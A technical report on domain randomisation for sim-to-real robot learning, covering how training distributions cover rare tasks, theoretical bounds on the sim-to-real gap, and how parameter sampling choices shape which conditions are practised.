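# Domain randomisation and its coverage of rare tasks

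## What is domain randomisation, and what does it train an agent to do?

Domain randomisation is a method for training a machine-learning system in simulation so that it still works outside the simulator. The system practises in thousands of slightly different virtual worlds, whose properties a program picks at random. If the variety is right, the real world will be like one more of these variations. Roboticists use the method most, because practising on real machines is slow and breaks them, and no simulator reproduces friction, motors and contact exactly.

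The system usually learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error for reward. An agent acts in an environment, and each action leads to a new situation and a numerical reward. The policy is the rule, nowadays a neural network, that turns the agent's observations into actions. An episode is one attempt, from the starting position to a fall or a time limit, and the return is the total reward in an episode. Most researchers discount the return, so that a reward *t* steps ahead counts γ^*t* as much as an immediate one, with γ a little below 1. Training adjusts the network to maximise the expected return.

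To simulate a legged robot, an engineer has to supply environment parameters, such as the friction between foot and floor, the mass of the body and the strength of the motors. Fixing all of them gives one specific environment, called a level. The program that turns parameter values into a level is the generator, and the parameters and generator together make up the parameterisation. For friction and mass, the generator mostly just passes the numbers to the physics engine. For terrain, it has to build the ground the robot moves over. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026) taught a robot to ride a mountain-bike trail by having it practise on 1,000 artificial stretches of trail, which a program built by sweeping a cross-section along a path and adding roots, drops, waves and curves.

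### The training loop

1. At the start of an episode, the program draws a value for each parameter. *Humanoid SRL* (2026), on a humanoid robot with extra limbs, gives typical ranges: it scales friction by a factor between 0.5 and 1.0, mass by one between 0.9 and 1.1, and motor strength by one between 0.95 and 1.05. Within each range all values are equally likely, and the draws are independent of one another.
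2. The generator builds the level that these values specify.
3. The agent runs its current policy in that level until the episode ends, while the program records observations, actions and rewards. The policy typically receives only what the robot's own sensors would deliver, so it does not know which friction it got.
4. A learning algorithm changes the network's weights so that actions which led to more return than expected become more probable. Then the loop starts again with fresh draws.

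Training involves millions of repetitions. Jenelten and colleagues simulated 4,096 bicycles at once on a single graphics card, collected 24 steps from each before every update, and made 16,000 updates. At 50 decisions a second, the total is about a year of riding.

Practice is a little messier than the list. On the bicycle, the program draws friction and mass only once, when the simulation starts, so each simulated bicycle keeps its own values for the whole run. It redraws the friction in the joints and a small outside force at every reset, and it shoves the robot every 2 to 12 seconds. The terrain also gets harder as the agent improves, which departs from the textbook method, where the distribution stays fixed. With thousands of copies running side by side, the average over a run still comes close to the average over the distribution of friction and mass, and that average is what the method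 optimises. In the form that Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, give it, with slightly simpler notation:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim P}\big[V(\pi,\xi)\big],\qquad V(\pi,\xi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t\ \Big|\ \pi,\xi\Big]$$

Here ξ is the set of drawn parameters, and *P* is the training distribution, which gives the probability of each level appearing in training. *V*(π, ξ) is the expected return of policy π on the level that ξ specifies. It is an expectation because the starting pose or sensor noise, for example, can vary randomly within a fixed level. The outer expectation averages over levels.

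So a level that comes up once in a thousand episodes carries a thousandth of the weight. The formula doesn't set a minimum standard for every level or refer to the place where the robot will eventually work. The designer has to account for both through the choice of *P*.

### From a quadcopter in 2016 to standard equipment

Vinitsky and colleagues cite a 1997 paper by N. Jakobi on evolutionary robotics as an early source of the idea. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a survey of 232 works, recounts the modern research, which began about twenty years later. In 2016 Sadeghi and Levine trained a flight policy in randomised computer models of buildings and flew a real quadcopter with it. Tobin and colleagues (2017) randomised textures, lighting and camera positions in synthetic images. A detector trained only on such images then located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres.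 This was not reinforcement learning, but the method works for any learner trained on simulated data. Peng and colleagues (2018) randomised how the simulated world behaves rather than how it looks, by varying mass, friction, damping and delay. Their robot pushed objects to a target with no further training on hardware.

The same year, J. Tan and colleagues found that randomising the dynamics alone did not get a four-legged robot walking outside the simulator. They first had to model its motors better, and then randomised only what remained uncertain. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube, automatically widening the randomisation ranges as the policy improved.

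By 2026 the method is routine. *Push the Limit* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls it standard and gives it one sentence in the main text. The humanoid in that paper ran 100 metres at an average of 7.14 metres per second without any training in the real world. He and Xu describe the choice of ranges as still largely empirical, and two papers that train the same bicycle robot make different choices. *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* (Bokser, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) randomises mass, friction, centre of mass, motor strength, controller gains, delay, sensor noise and outside forces. Jenelten and colleagues randomised fewer parameters over wider ranges, because this made tuning easier. They saw no clear benefit from randomising the motor controllers' gains. Tuning the ranges and the practice track still took them several months.

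Jenelten and colleagues tested the effect of randomisation by training one policy in the usual way and another with all random events and sensor noise switched off, then comparing the two in a simulator without randomness. The policy trained without randomisation did slightly better there. It rode a little more slowly, but on the hardest terrain it survived 88% of its runs, against 78% for the other. On the physical bicycle, however, policies trained without randomisation produced strong vibrations and fell at once.

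This result explains why researchers don't judge such policies by their score in the nominal simulator, but the evidence is rough. The simulated comparison rests on one training run per policy, and the paper doesn't report the number of falls on hardware. More importantly, the test removed the sensor noise together with the varied physics. A controller that reacts to every small change in its sensor readings might be expected to vibrate, so the missing noise may have contributed more to the failure than the constant friction and mass. Some randomness was clearly necessary, but it is unclear which part of it mattered.

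### What "covered" can mean

An engineer who says that training covered wet floors could mean that wet floors were possible in training, that they were common, or that the robot can walk on them. One of these can be true without the others, and much of the trouble with domain randomisation starts when somebody checks one and assumes the rest.

The support of the training distribution is the set of levels it can produce, however rarely. With the ranges from *Humanoid SRL*, a floor with 0.6 of the reference friction is inside the support, but a floor with 0.4 is outside, as is a load that adds 20% to the robot's mass. The usual expectation, as Lee (2026) states it in the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, is that randomisation can help when the real system lies within or near the trained variations, but guarantees nothing about arbitrary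 conditions.

A network can often handle a somewhat larger version of an obstacle it trained on. In *SSR* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated humanoid crossed a 90-centimetre gap and climbed a 45-centimetre platform, both beyond the hardest versions in its training. A fork in the trail is a different kind of problem from a wider gap. The artificial trails of Jenelten and colleagues never branched, and when the real bicycle met a fork, it took whichever path needed less steering. It usually got through, but it had no way of choosing a route.

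From here on, coverage means how much probability the training distribution puts on the levels that matter in deployment. Two distributions can have the same support but very different coverage. Jenelten and colleagues found an example in their simulation software, which draws one friction value for a surface at rest and another for a surface already sliding. Physics requires that the sliding value not exceed the resting value. By default, the software draws both independently from the same range and, if the sliding value is higher, lowers it to match the other. This happens half the time, so half of all simulated surfaces have two identical values. The researchers instead drew the sliding value first, then drew the resting value from the part of the range above it. Every combination that was possible before is still possible, but the surfaces are no longer concentrated at identical values.

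Drawing each parameter independently also makes combinations of extreme values rare. In the *Humanoid SRL* ranges, a friction factor below 0.55, a mass factor above 1.08 and a motor factor below 0.96 each have a probability of one in ten. A heavy, weak robot on a slippery floor appears in one episode in a thousand, so this combination has almost no coverage even though it is inside the support.

An agent can still learn a task poorly when training samples it often. Vinitsky and colleagues trained a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah with friction factors drawn evenly from 0.1 to 0.9 and mass factors from 0.5 to 1.5, then tested it across the same ranges. It scored 3,864 averaged over ten training runs, while an agent trained without randomisation scored 5,659 on the same test. The randomised agent did well at low friction and poorly at higher friction, although higher friction came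 up just as often in training. With a friction range of 0.5 to 1.5, the problem disappeared and the randomised agent was the most robust of those compared.

Vinitsky and colleagues suspect the average in the objective, because it lets an agent trade performance in one part of the range for performance in another. Averaging cannot be the only cause, and they also put part of the blame on difficulties of optimisation. The test average is very nearly the quantity that training was supposed to maximise, and the agent trained without randomisation scored higher on it, so the learning algorithm missed a policy that its own objective ranks higher. In notes from six years later, Lee gives the same warning about robots that take a goal as input, which may fail at some goals in a distribution's support even after seeing examples from that distribution.

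### Rare in training, common in use

In the rest of this report, a rare task is one that has low probability in training, however common it is in deployment. For example, the generator produces the heavy, weak robot on the slippery floor only once in a thousand cases, but a warehouse that uses a worn robot to carry crates across a wet loading bay faces those conditions every working day.

Jenelten and colleagues found such a mismatch when they took over the bicycle. Its training terrain consisted of symmetrical patches on which the robot followed randomly drawn speed and turning commands. They concluded that the agents were learning more skills than a descent requires, while the skills that matter for racing down a trail, the robot's whole job, were underrepresented. They replaced the terrain generator with one that produces trails in a single direction.

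An example with invented numbers shows why the average objective allows this. Suppose a walking robot meets dry floors in 99% of training episodes and ice in 1%. A brisk policy scores 100 on dry floors but 0 on ice, because the robot falls. A careful policy scores 98 on dry floors and 90 on ice. The brisk policy averages 99.0 in training and the careful one 97.9, so an optimiser that is working correctly will choose the brisk one. The careful policy has the higher average only if ice makes up more than about 2.2% of episodes. If the robot is then used only on ice, the brisk policy will score 0, where the careful one would have scored 90.

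The example assumes that the robot must walk the same way on both surfaces. A robot that could detect ice in its first few steps and remember it could walk briskly on dry floors and carefully on ice, so training would not have to sacrifice performance on either surface. The Half-Cheetah agents had no memory, so they could not adapt in this way. Even with memory, the robot would still have to learn how to walk on ice from one episode in a hundred.

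Return alone is a poor measure of the damage, because levels differ in how much return an agent can get. For example, in simulation, Huang and colleagues' humanoid recovered from all of the hardest shoves used in training when it ran at 5.5 metres per second, but from only 56% of the backward ones at 6.5. The drop may partly reflect a gap in learning, since 6.5 is above the speeds it had trained at. But at top speed its hip and knee motors already work at about 99% of their torque limits, so perhaps no policy could have saved many of those runs.

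Regret separates the two explanations. It is the best expected return that any policy could achieve on a level, minus the expected return of the agent in question:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\xi)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\xi)-V(\pi,\xi)$$

If a specialist could earn 100 on dry floors and 92 on ice, the brisk policy has a regret of 0 on the first and 92 on the second, while the careful policy has a regret of 2 on both. Every policy has low regret on a level that none can survive, however badly it scores. This is why several methods in unsupervised environment design, a family that chooses training levels by the agent's performance, use estimates of regret.

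Regret has to be estimated, because the best possible policy's performance is seldom known, and hardly ever on hardware. Jenelten and colleagues had the bicycle ride an indoor course with a slalom, a jump and a landing on stairs. It succeeded in 99% of simulated runs and in 8 of 10 real ones. The difference between these success rates is easy to measure, but it is not regret, because nobody knows how often the best possible policy would have succeeded on the real course. For an agent trained only in simulation, regret in the real environment is the sim-to-real gap, and any guarantee for domain randomisation has to bound this gap without observing it.

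## When is an agent trained on random environments guaranteed to do well in the real one?

Most theoretical work on this question starts from *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021), which bounds the sim-to-real gap of an ideal agent without using any data from the real environment. The guarantee is strong when training often samples environments close to the real one. It weakens in proportion as such environments get rarer, and if they are rare enough, it no longer rules out complete failure.

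### The real environment as one unknown level among many

Chen and colleagues model the simulator as a set of levels that have the same states, actions and rewards but differ in how actions change the state. One level, ξ\*, is the real environment, but the learner isn't told which. It can practise in every level without limit. An episode lasts *H* steps (the horizon), and each step earns between 0 and 1 point without discounting, so no agent can score more than *H* points below the best agent in an episode.

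Chen and colleagues also idealise the learner. They leave out neural networks and training algorithms, and suppose that training finds a policy, π_DR, with the highest possible average return over the training distribution *P*. They want to bound Gap(π_DR), the regret of this policy in the real environment relative to a specialist that knows ξ\* from the start. They take *P* to be uniform, but the central step of their argument works for any training distribution.

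### Why the policy needs memory

The trained agent has to infer its level from the episode, whereas the specialist already knows it. When the level is known, the current state is enough for choosing the best action. When it isn't, earlier states and actions contain information that the current state lacks, so the best policy generally depends on the whole history. Engineers approximate such policies with recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next.

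For example, suppose a machine has ten levers and looks the same in all ten levels. In each level, a different lever gives one point per pull and the others give nothing. An episode has 1,000 pulls. A policy without memory can't react to the points it receives, so it pulls at least one lever no more than 100 times on average. In the level where that lever gives points, the policy misses at least 900 points on average. A policy with memory can try the levers in turn and stay with the one that gives points, so it misses at most 9 points in any level.

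Many practical systems do without memory anyway. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges in a footnote that only policies with access to the history are formally complete under randomisation, but uses policies that see only the current state because they are simpler.

### From a good average to one particular environment

It is hard to work out what π_DR does, because all we know is that no policy has a higher average return over the training distribution. Chen and colleagues therefore compare it with a second policy, π̂, that they can construct explicitly. Suppose π̂ scores at most *C* points less than the specialist on every level. (For the levers, *C* is 9.) Then the average regret of π̂ over the training distribution is at most *C*. The average return of π_DR is at least as high as that of π̂, and the specialists' returns don't depend on either policy, so the average regret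 of π_DR is also at most *C*.

Regret is never negative. The real level's contribution to the average, which is its probability times its regret, therefore can't exceed the whole average:

$$P(\xi^*)\,\mathrm{Regret}(\pi_{DR},\xi^*)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim P}\big[\mathrm{Regret}(\pi_{DR},\xi)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim P}\big[\mathrm{Regret}(\hat\pi,\xi)\big]\ \le\ C$$

Dividing by the probability gives the lemma:

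$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_{DR})\ \le\ \frac{C}{P(\xi^*)}$$

With *M* equally likely levels, the bound is *M* times *C*.

This breaks down when a parameter can take any value in a range, because the probability of drawing exactly the real friction is zero. Chen and colleagues therefore look at a neighbourhood *B*_ε, which contains all levels within some distance ε of the real one. The same argument shows that the average regret inside *B*_ε is at most *C*/*P*(*B*_ε), so at least one level in it has a regret no higher than that. To get from this level to the real one, they assume smoothness: between two levels in the neighbourhood, the trained policy's return differs by at most *L* times their distance. The result is

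$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_{DR})\ \le\ \frac{C}{P(B_\varepsilon)}+2L\varepsilon$$

Chen and colleagues have *L*ε where this formula has 2*L*ε. Their proof uses the real environment's best return for every level, which can't be right in general, because some levels are easier than the real environment and allow a higher return. Using each level's own best return, and assuming that it also varies smoothly, fixes the proof. This adds the second *L*ε but doesn't change the division by the probability.

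### How large the bounds are

It remains to find *C*, the least an agent can lose if it knows the whole list of levels but not which of them is real. Chen and colleagues assume here that mistakes are recoverable. In every level, some policy must take the agent from any state to any other within an average of *D* steps, where *D* is called the diameter.

The easier case is a finite list of *M* levels that differ clearly. For any two of them, there must be a state and an action after which the probabilities of the next states differ by at least δ, summed over all next states. The agent can then find the real level by elimination. It picks two candidates, goes to the state where their predictions differ most, tries the telling action there many times, and strikes out the candidate that fits the outcomes worse. After *M* − 1 rounds one candidate is left, and the agent plays the best policy for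 it until the episode ends. The search takes a number of steps that grows with *M*². Multiplying by *M*, as in the lemma, gives

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_{DR})=O\!\left(\frac{D\,M^3\,\log(MH)\,\log^2(SMH/\delta)}{\delta^4}\right)$$

where *S* is the number of states and *O* hides a constant factor. The loss grows only with the cube of log *H*, so over a very long episode it becomes negligible. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, have since tightened the dependence on the horizon to log *H* itself. The factor *M*³ is still there.

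Without the separation condition, two levels may be so alike that the agent can't tell them apart in any reasonable number of trials. Chen and colleagues' second construction doesn't try to. The agent assumes that it is in the most lucrative level still on its list and plays the best policy for that one. If the world behaves as this level predicts, the agent earns what it hoped for, whether or not the guess was right. If the outcomes drift away from the prediction by more than chance would explain, it strikes the level out and takes the next. Here *C* grows with √*H*, and the lemma gives

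$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_{DR})=O\!\left(D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}\right)$$

The total loss grows with the length of the episode, but the loss per step shrinks towards zero. For any policy, with or without memory, Chen and colleagues construct a set of *M* levels and a choice of the real one for which the gap is at least of order √(*DMH*). The levels are nearly identical, so the agent needs much of the episode to find the one slightly better action. Apart from logarithms, this lower bound grows with *H* at the same rate as the upper bound, so no policy can guarantee slower growth in *H*. The upper bound is larger by a factor of *M*√*D*, and the *M* in that factor comes from the lemma.

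These results are about very long episodes. With a hidden constant of 1, 100 levels and a diameter of 20 steps, the second bound drops below the trivial value *H* only after about 11 billion steps, or seven years for a robot that makes 50 decisions a second. Real constants could be better or worse, but the theorem describes how the loss scales and shouldn't be used to predict an actual robot's loss.

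For infinitely many levels, Chen and colleagues prove

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_{DR})=O\!\left(\frac{D\sqrt{d_e\,H\,\log\big(H\cdot\mathcal N(\mathcal F,1/H)\big)}}{P(B_\varepsilon)}+L\varepsilon\right)$$

The numerator is again the loss of a constructed policy, but with two measures of complexity in place of *M*. Both describe a set 𝓕 that contains one function for each level. Each function takes a state, an action and a table λ, which rates every state by how much starting there helps an agent in long-run play, and returns the expected rating of the next state. The covering number 𝒩(𝓕, 1/*H*) is the smallest number of functions such that every member of 𝓕 lies within 1/*H* of one of them. The eluder dimension *d*_e is the length of the longest sequence of cases in which, for each case, some two functions in 𝓕 nearly agree on all the earlier cases but differ on that one. Roughly, the two numbers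 measure how much an agent must observe before it can predict what will happen in its level.

### Probability 0.1 and probability 0.000001

The denominator matters most for rare tasks. In the earlier lever machine example, with *C* = 9 and *H* = 1,000, if the real level has a probability of 0.1 in training, the ideal agent loses at most 90 of 1,000 points there, which is a useful guarantee. If the probability is 0.000001, the bound is 9 million points. No policy can lose more than 1,000 points, so even the worst policy satisfies that bound. The bound is uninformative whenever the probability is at or below *C*/*H*, which is 0.9% here.

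Longer episodes help, because the agent has to identify its level only once and can use that knowledge for the rest of the episode. If *C* stays at 9 however long the episode lasts, a probability of one in a million requires more than 9 million steps, or 50 hours at 50 decisions a second. If *C* instead grows with √*H*, as it can without the separation condition, the episode has to last about 51 years.

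Small probabilities like this arise easily. Suppose "near the real environment" means that every parameter lies in a window covering a tenth of its range. The probability is then 0.1 with one parameter and 0.000001 with six independent ones, and the bicycle designers in the previous section randomised more than six. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) raise this objection to the theorem in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations*. They argue that under uniform sampling in many dimensions, the chance of drawing an accurate model is exponentially small, so the designer needs strong prior knowledge of the real system to choose a good distribution.

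The objection is right for a fixed window, but the bound holds for every ε within the region where smoothness holds, so one can widen the window and accept a larger second term. Suppose that the real value lies in the middle of each range, that distance means the largest error in any one parameter as a fraction of its range, and that *C* is still 9. Suppose also that *L* is 1,000, so an error as large as the full range could lose the entire return. For one parameter, the best window is about a tenth of the range, and the bound is 190 points. For six, the best window covers two thirds of each range, and the bound is about 770 out of 1,000, which is weak but still below the full return. The bound is much better if the return hardly depends on most of the parameters. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how rare the real environment is for the purposes of this bound.

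Fitting the distribution to measurements can also raise the probability it gives to parameters near the true ones. Fickinger and colleagues prove that, with enough informative data, this probability exceeds one half.

### An empty bound does not mean a bad agent

An upper bound on the loss doesn't show that any loss occurs. Suppose that the tenth lever is the rewarded one in only one training episode in a million. The ideal agent tries the nine likelier levers first and pulls the tenth once they have all failed. It loses 9 points, while the lemma's bound is 9 million. Rarity is harmless here because the agent can consider the rare possibility without doing worse in the common levels.

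Chen and colleagues give an example in which the policy with the best average score across random levels does poorly in a rare one. An agent chooses repeatedly between two actions. The first earns half a point on average in every level. The second earns less than a quarter of a point in all levels except one, where it earns a full point. With episodes of 100 steps, the example has 405 equally likely levels. Trying the second action even once loses more than a quarter of a point in 404 of them, an average loss of about 0.25 points across all levels. It can gain at most 50 points in the remaining level, an average gain of only 0.12. The policy with the best average therefore never tries the second action, and in the rare level it averages 50 points per episode out of a possible 100, however many episodes it runs there.

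An agent can avoid this. If each attempt scores either one point or zero, the agent can repeat the second action until it first scores zero, then switch permanently to the first. This policy loses nothing in the rare level and less than half a point in each of the others. The lemma with *C* = ½ then gives a bound of about 200 for the average-optimal agent, whose actual loss is 50. The division by the probability therefore reflects a real loss, not just a crude proof. The average-optimal agent neglects the rare level because maximising the average requires it, not because it has failed to learn something.

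### What fails without each assumption

The lemma assumes very little, but *C* isn't always small. If the lever machine's first pull locks the agent's choice for the whole episode, the agent must commit before it can learn anything. With ten equally likely levers, it picks the wrong one nine times out of ten, with or without memory. Chen and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that without a finite diameter the gap can grow in proportion to *H*. They call the finite-diameter assumption natural and give the example of a mechanical arm, which can always move back to an earlier position. The assumption is much less natural for a walking robot or a bicycle in training, where a fall usually ends the episode, so the theorem doesn't cover a robot that can only discover ice by falling on it.

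Smoothness fails where a small change in a parameter has a large effect. For example, a tyre may grip at one friction value and slide at a slightly lower one. Frequent practice just above that threshold then gives no information about the regret just below it.

Chen and colleagues also assume that the real environment is one of the simulated levels, which is never exactly true of a physical robot. As and colleagues constructed a case in which the real environment is not in the set but lies arbitrarily close to every simulator in it. An agent takes one of two actions, then enters either a state that brings both reward and damage at every later step or a state that brings neither. In one version, the first action leads to the rewarding state with a probability of 55% in every simulator and 60% in reality. For the second action, the probabilities are 50% and 55%. The safety limit equals the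 expected damage at a probability of 55%. Training selects the first action, which brings more reward and exactly meets the limit in simulation but exceeds it in reality. No choice of training distribution prevents this, because all the simulators share the same error.

The example is weaker evidence against the theory than it may seem. The real damage exceeds the limit only slightly, which counts as a violation because the limit is hard, and the return doesn't suffer at all. As and colleagues also prove that the expected damage in reality exceeds the simulated average by at most a term proportional to the distance between simulated and real dynamics, though the constant of proportionality can be large for long tasks. Their method, SPiDR, adds a penalty during training wherever the randomised simulators disagree about the next state, and it kept two physical robots within their safety limits.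 Disagreement is only an estimate of the true error, which can't be measured in simulation. It can miss an error that all the simulators share, and the formal argument has to assume that their predictions are sufficiently spread out.

The last assumption is perfect optimisation. The randomised Half-Cheetah agent of Vinitsky and colleagues fell well short of it. It is easy to work out what such a shortfall does to the guarantee. If the average return of the trained policy is η points below the best possible, its average regret can be as high as *C* + η, and the lemma becomes

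$$\mathrm{Gap}\ \le\ \frac{C+\eta}{P(\xi^*)}$$

The optimisation error is divided by the same small probability. If a level appears once in a million episodes, an agent could lose all 1,000 points there and its average score would fall short by only a thousandth of a point, which is too small to see on any training curve.

### Continuous actions

Chen and colleagues also assume finite sets of states and actions, while most robots receive continuous motor commands. Later results on continuous control concern linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the command, plus noise, and the cost is quadratic in both.

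Hu and colleagues allow noisy, partial observations of such a system, but they train the agent to minimise its worst regret over all simulated levels instead of maximising its average return. This removes the denominator, because if some policy loses at most *C* on every level, then by definition so does the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. As before, the gap grows with √*H*, and no policy can avoid this. The real system must still be one of the simulated levels. The worst-case problem is also harder to solve than the average one, and they leave open how to solve it efficiently.

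Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, keep the average objective but use data from the real system. They estimate its parameters from *N* experiments and centre a narrow training distribution on the estimate. The controller's excess cost over the best possible one is then at most

$$\frac{8\,\mathrm{tr}(GF^{-1})}{N}+2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_P\,G)$$

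plus a confidence term that also shrinks as 1/*N* and a smaller remainder. The matrix *G* describes how sensitive the cost is to errors in the parameters, *F* how much information one experiment yields, and Σ_*P* the spread of the training distribution; tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In the second term, wider randomisation directly raises the bound. If the distribution narrows as the estimate improves, the whole excess falls as 1/*N*, which is the best rate that any method can achieve. Simply treating the estimate as the truth achieves the same rate, so with plenty of data the theorem gives no reason to randomise. Fujinami and colleagues expect the benefit to come when data are scarce, and support this with numerical experiments rather than a proof.

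Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, wrote that all the bounds they knew of for domain randomisation required at least a finite set of actions. The linear result is an exception, but it doesn't cover their machine, a cart with a hinged pole, which behaves nonlinearly because the pole swings through a half-turn. They relied on experiments instead.

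Rare systems also matter much more in the linear setting, because costs there have no upper limit. If a controller fails to stabilise even a millionth of the systems in the training distribution, its average cost is infinite, so the optimiser can't neglect those systems to do slightly better on the rest. In Chen and colleagues' setting, an agent earns at most one point per step, so total failure on a millionth of the levels lowers its average score by at most a millionth of *H*.

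## How does the parameterisation decide which tasks are sampled?

The bounds in the previous section are useful only if training often produces levels near the real one. Engineers seldom set the probability of such levels directly. They choose a range for each parameter, and the generator turns values sampled from these ranges into levels. The properties that matter for the task can therefore be distributed very differently from the parameters.

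### From parameters to features

A feature is a property of a level that matters for the task, such as where the goal is or how far a robot slides before it stops. Write φ(ξ) for the value of a feature on the level with parameters ξ. The probability of a feature value *v* is the total probability of all parameter settings that lead to it:

$$P_\varphi(v)=\sum_{\xi:\ \varphi(\xi)=v}P(\xi)$$

For continuous parameters, the sum becomes an integral, and the probability is calculated for an interval of feature values instead of a single value. If all settings are equally likely, *P*_φ(*v*) is the share of settings that produce *v*, so values that few settings produce are rare.

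Sampling a parameter uniformly can still sample its effects unevenly. Tian, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *ViLoMan*, trained a humanoid to walk up to a door and close it, and drew the friction coefficient μ under its feet uniformly from 0.3 to 1.2. Suppose the relevant effect is how far something slides before it stops. From a speed *s*, that distance is *d* = *s*²/(2*g*μ), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 2 metres per second, it is 17 centimetres with the highest friction and 68 with the lowest. The midpoint, 42.5 centimetres, corresponds to a friction coefficient of 0.48. Only a fifth of the friction range lies below 0.48, so a fifth of the training levels fall in the longer half of the range of stopping distances.

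When each parameter value gives a different feature value and the relation is smooth, the densities obey

$$p_d(d)=\frac{p_\mu(\mu)}{\left|\,\mathrm{d}d/\mathrm{d}\mu\,\right|}$$

Where the feature changes quickly with the parameter, a small range of parameter values maps to a wide range of feature values, so each feature value gets little probability. In the sliding example, the density is inversely proportional to the square of the distance, and the shortest slides are sampled 16 times as densely as the longest.

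The engineer could just as well draw the stopping distance uniformly from 17 to 68 centimetres and work out the friction from it. Half of the levels would then have a friction below 0.48. Both procedures are uniform and have the same support, but sampling the stopping distance gives these slippery floors two and a half times the coverage.

Uniform parameter ranges don't guarantee that training covers the features evenly. Uneven coverage can be acceptable. If the humanoid will work on dry floors, it may not need to spend as much as a fifth of its practice on long slides.

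### Units and coordinates

Many parameters are scale factors, which multiply a value from the robot's design. Tian and colleagues scaled the stiffness and damping of the leg and waist joints by factors between 0.5 and 2. They drew these factors log-uniformly, meaning that the logarithm of the factor is uniform. The density at a factor *x* is proportional to 1/*x*, and half of the draws fall below 1. A uniform draw from the same range would put only a third of them below 1 and give an average factor of 1.25, so the average simulated robot would be a quarter stiffer than the designed one.

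Isaac Lab, the software in which the bicycle robot trained, can sample masses and motor gains from a uniform, log-uniform or Gaussian distribution, with uniform as the default.

The choice changes the bound from the previous section, which divides by the probability of levels near the real one. If the real robot's stiffness factor is 0.6 and "near" means 0.55 to 0.65, the uniform draw gives this window a probability of 6.7% and the log-uniform draw gives it 12.1%. If the real factor is 1.9, a window of the same width still gets 6.7% from the uniform draw, but 3.8% from the log-uniform draw.

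There is a good argument for drawing scale factors log-uniformly. An engineer could describe the same joint by its compliance, which is one divided by the stiffness and also runs from 0.5 to 2. A uniform draw of stiffness puts one third of the robots below the designed stiffness, while a uniform draw of compliance puts two thirds there. A log-uniform draw of either puts half there, because taking a reciprocal only flips the sign of the logarithm. But a log-uniform draw doesn't sample every feature evenly. With log-uniform friction in the sliding example, about 34% of the levels would fall in the longer half of the range of stopping distances, compared with the original 20%.

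The choice between uniform and log-uniform sampling hardly matters for narrow ranges. Tian and colleagues drew the upper-body factors log-uniformly from 0.9 to 1.1, which puts 52.5% of them below 1, compared with 50% under uniform sampling. For a range from 0.1 to 10, the share below 1 would be 50% with log-uniform sampling and 9% with uniform sampling.

Quantities with a direction raise a similar problem. The shoves in Tian and colleagues' training have a forward and a sideways component, each uniform between −0.5 and 0.5 metres per second, so the possible horizontal shoves fill a square. A diagonal shove can reach 0.71 metres per second, but one directly from the front, back or side can't exceed 0.5. About 21% of the shoves are stronger than 0.5.

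For small disturbances of gravity, the same researchers instead drew a direction and a strength, with the strength uniform between 0 and 0.1 metres per second squared. Half of these disturbances are weaker than 0.05, compared with only an eighth if they were drawn uniformly from the volume of a sphere of radius 0.1.

Some designers choose to sample unevenly. *Player-1* (2026), on an agent that learns to play games from synthetic experience, uses triangular distributions for a game's look and camera, with the peak at the game's original values. If such a distribution is symmetric, the outermost tenth of the range at each end gets 2% of the draws, compared with 10% under a uniform distribution.

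### Constraints

Parameters often have to satisfy a rule, and the way a program enforces the rule changes how often each combination of values is sampled. In the bicycle robot's simulator, described in the first section, if the random draw makes dynamic friction (for a sliding surface) higher than static friction (for a surface at rest), the simulator lowers it to the static value. Half of all samples therefore have equal dynamic and static friction, although such combinations form only the edge of the permitted region.

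In a 2025 version of Isaac Lab's source code, the rule that keeps a surface's sliding friction from exceeding its static friction applies only if the user switches it on. With the rule off and identical ranges for both kinds of friction, half of the simulated surfaces have more friction while sliding than at rest, which is physically impossible.

Jenelten and colleagues' correction draws the dynamic value first. They had also considered drawing uniformly from the triangle that contains all permitted pairs, which a program can do by drawing both values independently and redrawing both whenever the pair breaks the rule. They decided against this because it pulls the average dynamic friction towards the low end.

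For the bicycle's friction range of 0.5 to 1.2, the effect of each procedure follows from a short calculation:

| Procedure | Static equals dynamic | Both below 0.6 | Both above 1.1 | Average dynamic | Average static |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws, dynamic lowered to static | 50% | 14.3% | 2.0% | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Dynamic first, static from the range above it | 0% | 1.1% | 14.3% | 0.85 | 1.03 |
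| Uniform over all permitted pairs | 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.73 | 0.97 |

The correction removes the pile-up and exposes the bicycle to a wider variety of differences between the two values. But it also makes surfaces that are slippery both at rest and in motion about 13 times rarer, from one in seven to roughly one in a hundred. Surfaces that grip well in both states become seven times as common. If the program drew the static value first and then the dynamic value from the range below it, these two shares would swap, with 14.3% of surfaces slippery in both states and 1.1% gripping well in both.

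The real bicycle sometimes lost its grip on slippery gravel. Jenelten and colleagues attribute such failures to details missing from the robot's map of the ground, so it is unclear whether more practice on slippery surfaces would have helped.

Moving invalid or unwanted values to a boundary can distort a distribution much more than this. In *Enabling Adaptive Agent Training in Open-Ended Simulators by Targeting Diversity*, Costales and Nikolaidis (2024) built several generators that rarely produce varied levels, to test a method for handling such generators. They had to build their own because researchers usually publish environments with carefully designed parameters. The examples therefore show what a bad parameterisation does, but give little evidence of how common bad ones are.

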